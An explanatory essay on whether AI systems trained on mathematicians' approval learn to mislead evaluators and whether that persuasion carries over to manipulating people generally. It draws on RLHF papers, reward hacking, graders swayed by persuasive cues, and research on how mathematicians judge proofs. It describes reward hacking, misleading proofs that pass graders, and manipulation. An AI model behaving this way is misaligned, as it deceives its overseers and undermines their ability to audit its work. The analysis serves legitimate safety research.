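# Whether persuasion learned on mathematician evaluators transfers to general manipulation

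## What does it mean for persuasion learned on mathematicians to transfer?

In approval training, a person (or a model imitating a person) scores an AI system's output, and training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. Developers use it where nobody can write a program that recognises good work, which is the case for a surprising amount of research mathematics. A system trained on mathematicians' approval should get better at mathematics, but it may also get better at winning approval for mathematics that doesn't deserve it. The question is whether that skill would stay limited to presenting proofs or grow into a wider ability and readiness to influence people.

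### How approval training works

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People wrote examples of good answers, and a language model learned to imitate them. Labellers then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used those rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much the labellers would like an output. Finally, the language model wrote new outputs, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) made high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward model is needed because having people judge every output would take too much of their time. Forty contractors supplied the labels, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge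 that the result fits the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers.

Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) did something similar for proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They gathered 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or critical gap. They then trained a "verifier" model to predict these scores, with a score reward of 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the experts'. The verifier's score became the main reward for training a model to write proofs. By the last two rounds of training, an automatic labelling procedure had entirely replaced the experts.

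Approval training can produce real mathematics, and the worry about persuasion is compatible with that. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the top human score was 90, and human experts assessed its proofs. Approval training also needs fewer resources than before. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small proof-writing model. The judge during its training was GPT-OSS-20B, an off-the-shelf language model chosen partly for its speed.

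### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

Three quantities matter here: whether the work is right, whether a human evaluator approves of it, and what the reward model predicts. These can differ, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them in a study of reading questions and programming.

> Claim: if 6 divides a², then 6 divides a.
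>
> Proof: 6 divides a × a. A number that divides a product divides one of its factors. So 6 divides a.

The claim is true, but the proof is invalid. It assumes that a number dividing a product must divide one of the factors, which holds only for primes. For example, 6 divides 3 × 4 but divides neither 3 nor 4. The same argument would "prove" that 12 divides a whenever 12 divides a², which is false for a = 6. A valid proof treats the primes 2 and 3 separately. Each divides a × a, so each divides a, and therefore 6 divides a. On DeepSeek's scale, the error is a critical gap, so the proof scores 0.

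Suppose a mathematician has three minutes to judge the proof. She tries a few values of a, finds that the claim holds each time, half-recognises the rule from her student days and gives the proof a score of 1. The reward model, trained on many such verdicts, gives it 0.8 because short proofs that use a familiar rule have usually passed. A colleague happens to think of 3 × 4, sees that the claim fails and gives the proof 0, but the reward model's score is still 0.8.

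Suppose the proof says "by Euclid's lemma", the name of the true rule about primes, instead of stating the false rule. The colleague no longer sees the false sentence and approves the proof, even though the mathematics is no better. A valid proof, meanwhile, may be rejected because it splits into forty cases over eleven pages and the reader loses track.

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as right. It deserves its own number because the overall approval rate hides it:

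approval rate = (share right × share of right work approved) + (share wrong × false positive rate)

Suppose 40% of a system's proofs are correct, and evaluators approve 90% of the correct proofs and 30% of the incorrect ones (the false positive rate). They then approve 54% of all proofs (0.36 + 0.18). Training could raise approval to 66% by increasing the share of correct proofs to 60%, or by raising the false positive rate to 50% without improving the proofs. A developer who tracks only the approval rate can't tell these two outcomes apart.

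Getting to 66% by the bad route is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple example. A model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table and write out the resulting twelve-digit string, but the automatic checker tests only the last pair. A response with the right last pair and garbage before it earns the same reward as a correct response, so the reward doesn't push the model toward the correct one.

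Graders of proofs also have blind spots, though less obvious ones. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that adding persuasive cues to mathematics solutions raised the scores from every model judge tested. Even the relatively robust GPT-4o gave inflated scores on five of six benchmarks when the added text appealed to the obligation to return a favour. A grader can also be misled without flattery or training. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a system that keeps revising a proof in response to a grader's comments and ends with a flawed proof that looks largely fine to that grader. The paper offers its explanation as a hypothesis and only likens the effect to reward hacking. If repeated feedback on a single proof can do this, a training run that repeatedly rewards a model based on the same grader's verdicts has at least as much opportunity to produce proofs that mislead the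 grader.

A system trained against a reward model never interacts with the mathematicians whose judgments the reward model learned from. Wen and colleagues point out that fooling the reward model is easier than fooling people, and less harmful, because people who recognise bad output can reject it. Approval training produces persuasion in any interesting sense only if what works on the reward model also works on the mathematicians. The question of whether it works on anyone else arises only if it does.

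### Why anyone would train on approval

Mathematics seems to need approval training less than any other subject, because computers can check proofs. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) calls Lean's compiler "an incorruptible referee". A model can get a correctness reward based on Lean only by producing a valid proof, however persuasive its writing is.

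Most mathematics, however, is not in Lean. The main database of mathematical publications lists 4.5 million items, according to *Formalizing All Indexed Mathematics as a Benchmark for General Reasoning* (Mayeux, 2026). Mathlib, Lean's principal library, is a selective collection of foundations, and new papers still far outnumber projects to formalise old ones. *MathAdv* (2026), which presents a set of test problems, reports that some problems in Riemannian geometry cannot yet be stated in Lean because Mathlib lacks the definitions. *MathlibLemma* (2026) notes that a conceptually easy proof can stall when small "obvious" facts are missing, and that many researchers remain reluctant to write formal proofs at all.

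AI systems now do much of the formalising themselves, so this obstacle is shrinking, but it remains. When OpenAI released 722 machine-written manuscripts in October 2026, about 42% of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest need readers to check them. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) observes that no automatic check can decide whether a proof in ordinary language is correct, and that when a model grades such proofs during training, its errors become part of the objective.

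A Lean proof also leaves something for people to judge. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, one can trust a solution that passes so long as the problem statement was formalised correctly. The Lean code can also differ from the written proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code for OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have produced two different proofs. The compiler could not have caught the mismatch because it checks only the code.

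Mathematicians also want some things, such as clarity, that no checker could verify even in principle. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the October manuscripts as AI rubbish. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI has promised better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases. A developer who wants to train a model for better exposition needs judgments from readers or from a model of readers.

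Importance and choice of problem are in the same position, and researchers have already trained models on them. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge model on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date and including mathematics, to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. On mathematics pairs, one version's accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.7%. A second model then proposed research ideas, the judge compared them in a tournament, and each idea's win rate became its reward. This is approval training with a whole research community as the evaluator and citations as a proxy for approval, because it rewards ideas for resembling work that colleagues cite, without checking whether the ideas are good.

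### Persuasion, manipulation and clear exposition

Persuasion is not sinister in itself, and mathematicians persuade each other all the time, mostly by giving proofs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation gets around a person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. Under the study's definition, manipulation does this "deliberately", which is hard to apply to a trained model because training can favour misleading text even when nothing in the system deserves to be called an intention. It is therefore safer to identify manipulation by how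 the influence works than by the intention behind it.

Clear exposition is writing that helps a reader find out whether an argument holds. In the formula above, it raises the share of correct work that evaluators approve, and it lowers the false positive rate because it makes errors easier to see. Manipulation, by contrast, raises the false positive rate.

A list of suspicious phrases cannot separate good exposition from manipulation. "By Euclid's lemma" is good exposition in the sound proof about 2 and 3, because it tells the reader which fact to check, but it is misleading in the broken proof. A rising false positive rate is not conclusive either, because training may remove a system's crude mistakes and leave subtle ones that any reader would miss, however honest the presentation. To show manipulation, an experimenter would have to hold the error fixed and vary the presentation.

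### Knowledge, skill and disposition

"Transfer" means that training in one setting changes behaviour in a setting the training did not include. At least three things could transfer here.

One thing that might transfer is a system's evaluator model, meaning its representation of what a judge knows, checks and responds to. In the invented example, this would contain facts such as "she tests small cases" and "he trusts a lemma with a name". Some of this knowledge is specific to mathematicians, but some, such as the comfort people take in a term they recognise, may apply to readers of any kind. There is some evidence that knowledge of judges transfers between similar ones. The judge trained by Tong and colleagues also predicted citations in fields absent from its training, and Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT's answers at about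 the same rate as those who had. But the judges in each study were closely related, being scientists citing papers in one and labellers rating chatbot answers in the other, and misleading a judge takes considerably more than predicting or pleasing one.

A system's skill at influencing judges is what it can do when asked, and its disposition is what it does when nobody asks. A highly skilled system might never mislead anyone unless instructed to, in which case the danger lies mostly with the people who give the instructions. A system that is inclined to mislead but bad at it would tend to get caught.

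Akbulut and colleagues give an empirical reason to measure skill and disposition separately. In nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, they had Gemini 3 Pro argue for one side of choices about public policy, finance and health. With some participants, they told the model to use manipulative cues. With others, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. These measures match disposition and skill only roughly, because even the model told not to deceive had a hidden goal, so its behaviour was not quite unprompted, and the measure of success counted honest persuasion along with manipulation. Still, the result means that evidence of skill can't replace evidence of disposition, or the reverse.

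### Two views

On the narrow view, a system that learns to exploit mathematicians' approval has learned only how to present proofs to them. It exploits habits specific to mathematics, such as trust in a named lemma or impatience with routine cases, so the skill has little use elsewhere.

On the general view, a system trained on mathematician evaluators learns ways of modeling and influencing them that also work on people in general. A system that had learned to get a bad proof past a referee would also be better at misleading a patient, an investor or a voter, and perhaps more likely to try.

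Intermediate positions are possible, since knowledge of judges might carry over while the readiness to exploit them does not.

No published study appears to have tested either view directly by training a system on mathematicians' approval and then measuring manipulation outside mathematics. For now, both views rest on arguments and on related studies, in which researchers have trained systems on approval in other subjects, tested persuasion on other audiences, or observed bad behaviour spreading from one kind of task to another.

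## What are the arguments on each side?

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) set out the ideas behind the general view in *Thoughts on Human Models*, written while they worked at DeepMind and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The essay concerns future systems as broadly capable as people and does not discuss mathematicians. It warns against "human models", which means roughly anything a system has learned about what people want, approve of or do. An evaluator model is a specialised human model, so the warnings apply to it if they are sound.

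### Judges who can no longer check

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want from the procedures people use to judge whether they have got it, such as approval after a limited look.

Suppose engineers ask an AI system to design the public transport of a new city. They test it in isolation, first on invented city data and then on stranger data, and each time it produces a sensible-looking plan with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the system models humans is an important factor in whether the engineers should build what it proposes for the real city. If it knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, a plan that looks good probably is good, because the system had no other way to make it look good. If it also knows what planners like to see, the plan could look good because of either kind of knowledge. The engineers can't easily find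 out which, because they check the plan with the same human judgement that the system has learned about.

The engineers have lost an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that human modelling raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the judgement used to audit them, meaning how much can be learned about one from the other. They compare it to studying for an exam. If a student studies the material, her score is a fair measure of what she knows. If she studies past papers instead, the score measures how good she is at passing the exam, and the higher it gets, the less it reveals about her knowledge.

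An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect mathematics. If, as before, a system's proofs are right 40% of the time, and evaluators approve 90% of the right proofs and 30% of the wrong ones, then two-thirds of the approved proofs are right. If a second mathematician then reads each approved proof, and makes mistakes at the same rates but for unrelated reasons, 86% of the proofs that pass both readers are right. But if training has found a way of writing that works on mathematicians in general, so that her verdict always matches the first reader's, the figure stays at two-thirds, and adding a third reader wouldn't raise it either.

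Kumar and Garrabrant admit that avoiding human models does not remove the problem entirely. When developers keep only the systems whose output looks good, they already select for output that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than pressure during training because it acts less often. In approval training, the pressure acts during training, because the judge's score helps decide every change to the model.

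A defender of the narrow view can accept all of this. If mathematicians could no longer check proofs independently, that would be a serious problem for mathematics, but defenders of the general view would still have to show that the same persuasion works on patients and voters.

### From modelling people to manipulating them

Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Design space means the range of systems that developers might build, with similar designs close together. Developers make mistakes, so they may build a similar system instead of the one they intended. A good psychological model of people helps a system predict what mistakes they will make, what loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond to its behaviour. If a system with such a model goes wrong, it has the means to manipulate people.

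While OpenAI researchers were fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, and wrote it fluently. The model wasn't manipulating anyone, but because of one wrong sign, the reward's information about what people dislike trained the model to produce it.

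One reader of the essay thought the talk of closeness bordered on magical thinking and offered a counterexample. A data scientist at a police department trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes will be solved, so that detectives can spend their time on those. The predictions would also be useful to a criminal, but nobody would advise against the project on the grounds that the model is "close" to one that attempts the perfect crime.

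That is a fair objection to the sentence as written, but it depends on the police model only making predictions. A language model trained on approval also chooses what to write, and it is rewarded for choices that please the judge. In such a system, predicting a reader is much closer to influencing one.

Garrabrant later clarified what he meant by closeness in a 2021 debate with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. His main worry had become that overseers couldn't tell whether a system was thinking about people legitimately or in order to manipulate them. He still saw a risk that a system that models people might spontaneously start manipulating them, but this was no longer his main worry. He thought that with twenty years of hard work, researchers might learn to look inside a system and distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing manipulative thoughts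 about people from legitimate ones.

The argument that manipulation would be hard to detect is strong when applied to proofs. If a system trained only against a proof checker were found to be reasoning about its readers, its developers would have good grounds for alarm. Developers would learn very little from the same discovery about a system trained on mathematicians' approval, because that system is supposed to reason about readers in order to write clearly. Still, manipulation could be rare even if it is hard to detect.

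Research on small children suggests that learning to model other minds can lead readily to misleading them. *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015) reports that three-year-olds who had been unable to lie began to deceive consistently in a hide-and-seek game after they were taught about mental states, such as what another person knows or believes. The effect lasted more than a month, and children taught about physical concepts instead lagged significantly behind. But the game rewarded deception, so the children already had a motive and lacked only the understanding. The link looks weaker in ordinary childhood, because meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find only small associations between understanding other minds and telling lies.

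### What a language model knows before training on approval

A language model has usually learned a lot about other minds before any approval training begins. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of human writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that this teaches the model something about the people who did the writing, because it can continue a passage better if it infers what sort of person probably wrote it, including that person's beliefs and goals. The paper surveys findings that even the error-prone models of 2022 made such inferences, and that these shaped what the models wrote next.

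Andreas's claim is about writers, but a manipulator needs to understand readers. This difference may be small, because much writing, such as referee reports, book reviews and angry forum replies, responds to something the writer has read. A model that predicts a referee's report from a manuscript must have learned something about how referees read.

The best argument for the general view is that approval training only has to bring into use the knowledge of people that a system already has, by rewarding it for choosing words according to their likely effect on the reader. Nothing in that lesson is specific to mathematics. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that developers could make AI less likely to form models of humans by training it in virtual worlds instead of on human text and video. The proof-writing systems described so far are language models, so they have already been trained on human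 text.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly draws on what a model already knows. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics in two ways: by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions, and by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations much less than imitation did. On mathematical questions, it mainly changed the model's use of logical words such as "But" and "So", while imitation changed its use of many words unrelated to the task. However, because the reward was for correctness, the experiment can't show which knowledge about people, if any, a model would draw on if it were rewarded for evaluators' approval.

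The pretraining argument is stronger as a warning about what a system will do unasked than about what it can do. If a language model already knows how to influence people, it can do so when asked, whether or not a mathematician ever scores its proofs. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro argued for assigned positions on health and finance because they told it to. Developers also commonly train models on ordinary labellers' approval long before any specialist gets involved. Mathematicians' approval might therefore add very little skill, but it could add a disposition to mislead, since a system that can mislead readers on request may learn from its rewards to do it without a request.

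### Why training might settle for a habit

The narrow view starts from the fact that reinforcement learning can't reward a tactic the model never tries. Among the tactics the model does try, simple ones have a great advantage because they turn up early and often.

A model trained on mathematician evaluators may learn only a habit of style that doesn't work on other people. Suppose naming a famous lemma in a wrong proof raises its chance of approval from 30% to 45%, while adapting the proof to the particular reader would raise it to 50%. Naming a lemma takes three words, and the model will do it by accident in its first hundred attempts. Adapting to the reader requires working out who she is, what she knows and where she will stop checking. Once the model names a lemma in every proof, adapting can add only five more percentage points, so training may never teach it to adapt. Naming the lemma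 would not help the model persuade someone who has never heard of it.

The case is stronger when the evaluator is a reward model. Its scoring is fixed, so unless it is also given a description of the reader, it gives a proof the same score whoever the intended reader is. A system trained against it then gets no reward for working out who the reader is.

But the tactic that is easiest to learn does not keep working. Developers who notice many unnecessary lemmas will tell evaluators to look out for them, or retrain the reward model. The habit then stops being rewarded, and the model learns another. After enough rounds, or with enough different evaluators, a single general rule about readers might be simpler to learn than a long list of habits with exceptions. The argument against transfer is therefore strongest for one short training run against one unchanging judge. Unfortunately, it gets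 weaker as developers do more to vary and repair the judges, which careful developers would do.

A second argument for the narrow view is that a mathematician reading a proof carefully checks whether each step follows from the ones before. A confident tone may help a bad proof get past a hurried reader, but to get past a careful one, the error has to be hidden in the mathematics. For example, the proof might swap two limits where the swap usually works, or apply a theorem whose conditions fail in one odd case. Hiding such errors requires a great deal of mathematics and hardly any psychology, and there is no obvious way to use that skill to manipulate a person choosing a pension.

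Those who expect the skill to transfer would argue that placing an error well requires knowing where readers stop checking, and that people reading other material, such as pension documents, also stop checking at some point. Whether the skill transfers depends on whether the system has learned thousands of facts about limits and theorems or one general rule about attention that also applies to mathematics. A flawed proof that persuades evaluators is consistent with both, so it can't settle the question alone.

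Training on written proofs also gives a system no live feedback. The system submits a finished proof and gets back a single number, too late to revise that proof. It therefore gets no practice at noticing a doubt and answering it right away, as a salesman does when a customer frowns. That skill seems important for manipulating someone in conversation.

But over a whole training run the system gets a great many verdicts, and it could still learn from this slow feedback what tends to satisfy people. Some developers also let a system revise a proof in response to a grader's comments, as in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, which is close to a conversation. And some manipulation, such as a misleading leaflet, doesn't involve a conversation at all. The lack of live feedback is therefore a reason to expect less transfer to conversation, but a much weaker reason to expect less transfer to other writing.

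### The task or the source of feedback?

The debate between Garrabrant and Shah centered on whether a system's task or the human feedback that trains it determines how much the system models people.

Shah thought that how much a system models humans depends mainly on its task, and much less on where its training feedback comes from. On a scale from 0 to 10, a system that does physics would sit low and one that does marketing would sit high. On this account, a developer could use human oversight to train a very capable physics system that knows little about people and doesn't try to manipulate them. Mathematics is at least as remote from human affairs as physics, so Shah's position favours the narrow view.

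Garrabrant replied that oversight introduces human information even if the task has no human content, because anyone who judges how the work was done brings the peculiarities of human judgement to it. Shah partly agreed. He said feedback on results can be nearly independent of humans, because a prediction in physics is right or wrong whoever checks it. But feedback on process depends more on the people giving it, because nobody has a tidy, human-independent rule for judging reasoning. He guessed that process feedback would multiply the human information in a physics system by about ten, though he said he had made that number up, and would increase it by about 1% in a system that does sales or marketing. Near the end, he acknowledged that he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim because he hadn't appreciated this point.

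Grading proofs is almost by definition feedback on process, because a proof is a piece of reasoning and the evaluator judges whether that reasoning is good. Huan and colleagues instead rewarded correct final answers, which is feedback on results. A system trained on mathematicians' approval is therefore a clear example of the case in which Shah conceded most.

It is less clear how much he conceded. As an illustration, if process feedback adds the same amount of human information to both systems, and the physics system starts with 1 unit, a tenfold increase adds 9 units. If those 9 units are a 1% increase for the sales system, it started with 900. After the feedback, the physics system has 10 units and the sales system has 909, about ninety times as much. On those figures, mathematicians' approval would teach a system far more about people than a proof checker would, but very little compared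 with a job in sales, so each side can cite part of the result.

The calculation also leaves out pretraining. Shah and Garrabrant were mostly discussing how much information about people gets into a system, and their examples included programs that learn the board game Go by playing against themselves. Pretraining gives a language model a vast amount of human information before approval training starts, so 9 more units would make little difference to the total. The open question is whether approval training changes how the model uses that information, and their scale doesn't measure that.

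Garrabrant and Shah also disagreed about what to do. Garrabrant wanted more research on systems that don't model people, because he was pessimistic about every plan and thought this one was neglected. Shah expected good oversight to prevent manipulation even if a system learned something about its overseers. He also favoured steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. A developer of mathematical AI who followed Garrabrant would use proof checkers wherever they suffice, while one who followed Shah would worry mainly about the quality of the human grading.

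### What human learning suggests

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people for more than a century. They call it near transfer when a skill carries over to a closely related subject, as when algebra helps with geometry, and far transfer when it carries over to a loosely related one, as when algebra helps with Chinese (Gobet and Sala, 2022, *Cognitive Training*). If a mathematician's skills don't carry over to subjects outside mathematics, perhaps a mathematical AI system's skills won't either.

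In classic experiments from 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, showing them the true area after each guess, and then tested them on other shapes. In all cases but one, people improved more on shapes like the ones they had practised. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only where two tasks share identical elements. The exception was a person who had noticed their own tendency to guess too low and learned to correct for it, which helped with any shape.

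Later work has mostly counted against far transfer. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled experiments on whether chess, music and working-memory training improve children's thinking and school results. Chess instruction came with a gain of 0.34 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. But many of the experiments compared trained children with children who did nothing special, so the gain could come from the excitement of a new activity. For music, the gain was 0.25 standard deviations against children who did nothing special and 0.03 against children who did some other activity. For working memory, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Near transfer was much larger. Memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations, even against children who did another activity. A later review by Gobet and Sala covered 332 samples and 21,968 participants,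 and estimated far transfer at zero after correcting for placebo effects and unpublished studies.

Some researchers doubt that a single number can describe how well learning transfers. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of the previous century of research, attributes the long dispute to researchers comparing unlike things. It lists nine ways training and test can differ, including subject matter, social setting, purpose, and whether the task is written or spoken. It concludes that there is substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but that researchers have not tested the conditions that matter for many key questions. Gobet and Sala reply that whether different kinds of training have different effects can be tested, and that when they tested it, the differences were no larger than statistical noise. But they tested brain training, video games, chess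 and music, not whether a person who learns to persuade one kind of reader gets better at persuading another.

That omission limits how much the human evidence supports the narrow view. Most of these experiments tested whether practice at one activity makes people cleverer in general. For the general view to be right, approval training only has to lead a system to apply abilities it already has to a new purpose. The person who learned to correct low guesses did something like that with a single rule. On the list of nine differences, moving from a proof to a written health leaflet changes the subject and the purpose but keeps the medium and, perhaps, much of what makes a reader agree, so it isn't clear that this counts as far transfer.

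A language model also differs from a human trainee, because training it on mathematics can change its performance in other areas in ways that human learners show nothing much like. In an experiment by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised a model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 42.6% to 57.7%, and its score on a coding test from 29.7% to 40.6%. Its average on four tests that need little reasoning, covering things like conversation and following instructions, rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. Training the model to imitate worked solutions instead lowered that average to 29.0% or 21.1%, depending on the style of solution.

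However, about nine-tenths of the encouraging figure comes from one test of conversational question answering, where the original model scored only 10% and the trained one 28.2%. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics, which gives 29.3% for the four low-reasoning tests but less than 5% when the conversational test is left out. A pretrained model that has never been taught how to answer may score badly just because it answers in the wrong form, and mathematical training could fix that without making it any better at conversation. The study also examined more than twenty models from other developers, and most of those that did well at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other subjects.

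The narrow view's analogy with people and the general view's appeal to the difference between people and language models are both inconclusive. The training method can apparently determine whether a language model gains or loses ability outside mathematics, which is a good reason not to expect one answer for all approval training.

### A toy calculation

Some of the disagreement is about quantity, and an example helps show which quantities matter. Suppose a piece of writing can contain general persuasive cues (G), which sway everyone, and disciplinary ones (D), which sway only mathematicians. A calm, confident tone might be a general cue, and the name of a respected lemma might be a disciplinary one. Each unit of a cue adds one unit of approval from anyone it sways.

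approval from a mathematician = G + D

approval from a lay reader = G

Training on mathematicians' approval now adds 0.5 to G and 2 to D, so mathematicians' approval rises by 2.5 and lay readers' approval by 0.5. This means 20% of the gain carries over to lay readers. That is roughly what the narrow view describes, although even here there is some transfer.

The transfer could be smaller. If jargon puts lay readers off, so that each unit of D lowers their approval by 0.25 units, the 2 units of D cancel the 0.5 gained from G and nothing transfers.

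Suppose instead that the system has learned to work out which cues a given reader responds to and to supply those, rather than a fixed set. With mathematicians it still uses 0.5 of G and 2 of D, so its training results look the same. With a lay reader it drops the lemmas and puts the same effort into cues that work on her, such as a story about someone like herself, which it knows from pretraining. The gain is 2.5 if it judges her perfectly, and 2.5 × h if it judges her imperfectly and only a share h of its effort works on her.

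| What the system learned from mathematicians | Gain with lay readers | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cues, and jargon puts lay readers off | 0 | 0% |
| Fixed cues, and lay readers ignore jargon | 0.5 | 20% |
| To infer each reader's weights, with h = 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| To infer each reader's weights perfectly | 2.5 | 100% |

These systems all gain exactly 2.5 with mathematicians, so a developer who saw only the training scores couldn't tell them apart. She would have to test each system on other readers, or tell it who will be reading and see whether its writing changes.

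The example favors the general view by assuming that effort spent on a lay reader gains as much approval as effort spent on a mathematician, and that approval of a proof and approval of, say, an insurance policy are on the same scale. Neither assumption is likely to be true. The example also covers only skill, not disposition.

Even a high rate of transfer to lay readers wouldn't prove that a system models its readers. If training happened to add 2 to G and 0.5 to D, 80% of the gain would transfer to lay readers through fixed cues alone. The system could then persuade the public with habits it learned from training on mathematicians, without representing anything about either group.

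## What sways mathematicians when they judge AI-written work?

Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that some mathematicians sometimes become highly confident of a claim because of examples or authority, and that a proof sometimes leaves them with doubts. They consider the traditional view, that mathematicians become certain only by following a deduction, too simple. If that view were true, a system trained on mathematicians' approval would have little to exploit.

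### The author's name

In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos report three experiments on reputation. In the first, 190 research mathematicians at Australian and British universities and 194 undergraduates at three highly ranked British universities volunteered to rate online how persuasive they found various arguments. The experiment compared ratings from readers who knew that an authority had written the argument with ratings from those who didn't. The three experiments showed that, in some situations, both mathematicians and students find an argument more persuasive when it comes with an expert's name. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that the name matters only when the reader is already unsure whether the argument works.

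Readers of research proofs are often unsure whether a proof is correct, because even a competent reader can't check every step at a glance. An AI system has no reputation of its own, but it can gain credibility by citing someone respected. In principle, it could benefit both from making a step hard to check and from attaching a respected name to it.

A higher rating does not necessarily mean that the reader would have accepted the proof. *How persuaded are you?* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2008) identifies at least five ways to interpret a question about how persuasive an argument is. But *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* describes interviews in which nine mathematicians judged six arguments, supposedly by colleagues or by undergraduates, and their verdicts on identical arguments also shifted with the supposed author. Nine people are too few to show how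 large the effect is.

Mathematicians also rely on each other. One said that Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, "must be right", partly because the community would have found any mistake and partly because Perelman's earlier work had been reliable. That is reasonable for a proof that many experts have studied for years, but it doesn't work for hundreds of machine-written manuscripts that appear on a single day.

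### How mathematicians check a proof

Published proofs leave gaps that readers have to fill. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos summarise a 2008 study in which Keith Weber analysed how research mathematicians decide whether a proof is valid. The mathematicians regularly filled gaps as they read, sometimes by deduction but often with an informal argument or by trying an example or two. Several said they might read an expert's proof differently from a student's, perhaps by checking for longer before they rejected a step in the expert's.

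Checking a claim on examples saves time, but it can mislead. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. A reader who tested the claim "n² + n + 41 is always prime" on a few small values would accept it. If evaluators check proofs this way, a false claim that holds for every value they try earns the same reward as a true one, so training does not discourage it.

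Mathematicians also disagree about what counts as a valid proof. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) showed a purported proof in undergraduate calculus to 109 research mathematicians, who disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. A developer who hired mostly applied mathematicians as evaluators would therefore reward a system more for the same argument than one who hired mostly pure mathematicians. Those who rejected the proof were also more confident than those who accepted it, so some approval comes from readers with doubts. If Inglis and Mejia-Ramos are right, these readers are the most likely to be swayed by a respected name.

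One calculus proof can't show how common such disagreement is, and other evidence suggests that it depends on the type of proof. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments qualified as proofs. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as atypical and largely agreed about proofs that used standard methods.

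Presentation alone affects how persuasive mathematicians find visual arguments. In *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) found that both mathematicians and successful undergraduates were significantly more persuaded when text described the picture. They suggest that the words make mathematicians worry less about relying on an image. The text may simply be good exposition, and only a test with a misleading picture could show whether it also makes bad arguments more persuasive.

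Opinions of a proof's other qualities vary even more. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, found widespread disagreement about one proof's beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness. *As Thurston Says* reports that the proof came from a book of famously neat proofs and that 112 mathematicians judged how well each of twenty adjectives described it. One group found it beautiful, precise and useful, a second found it useful and little else, and a third rated it low on everything. Neither field nor career stage significantly predicted their opinions.

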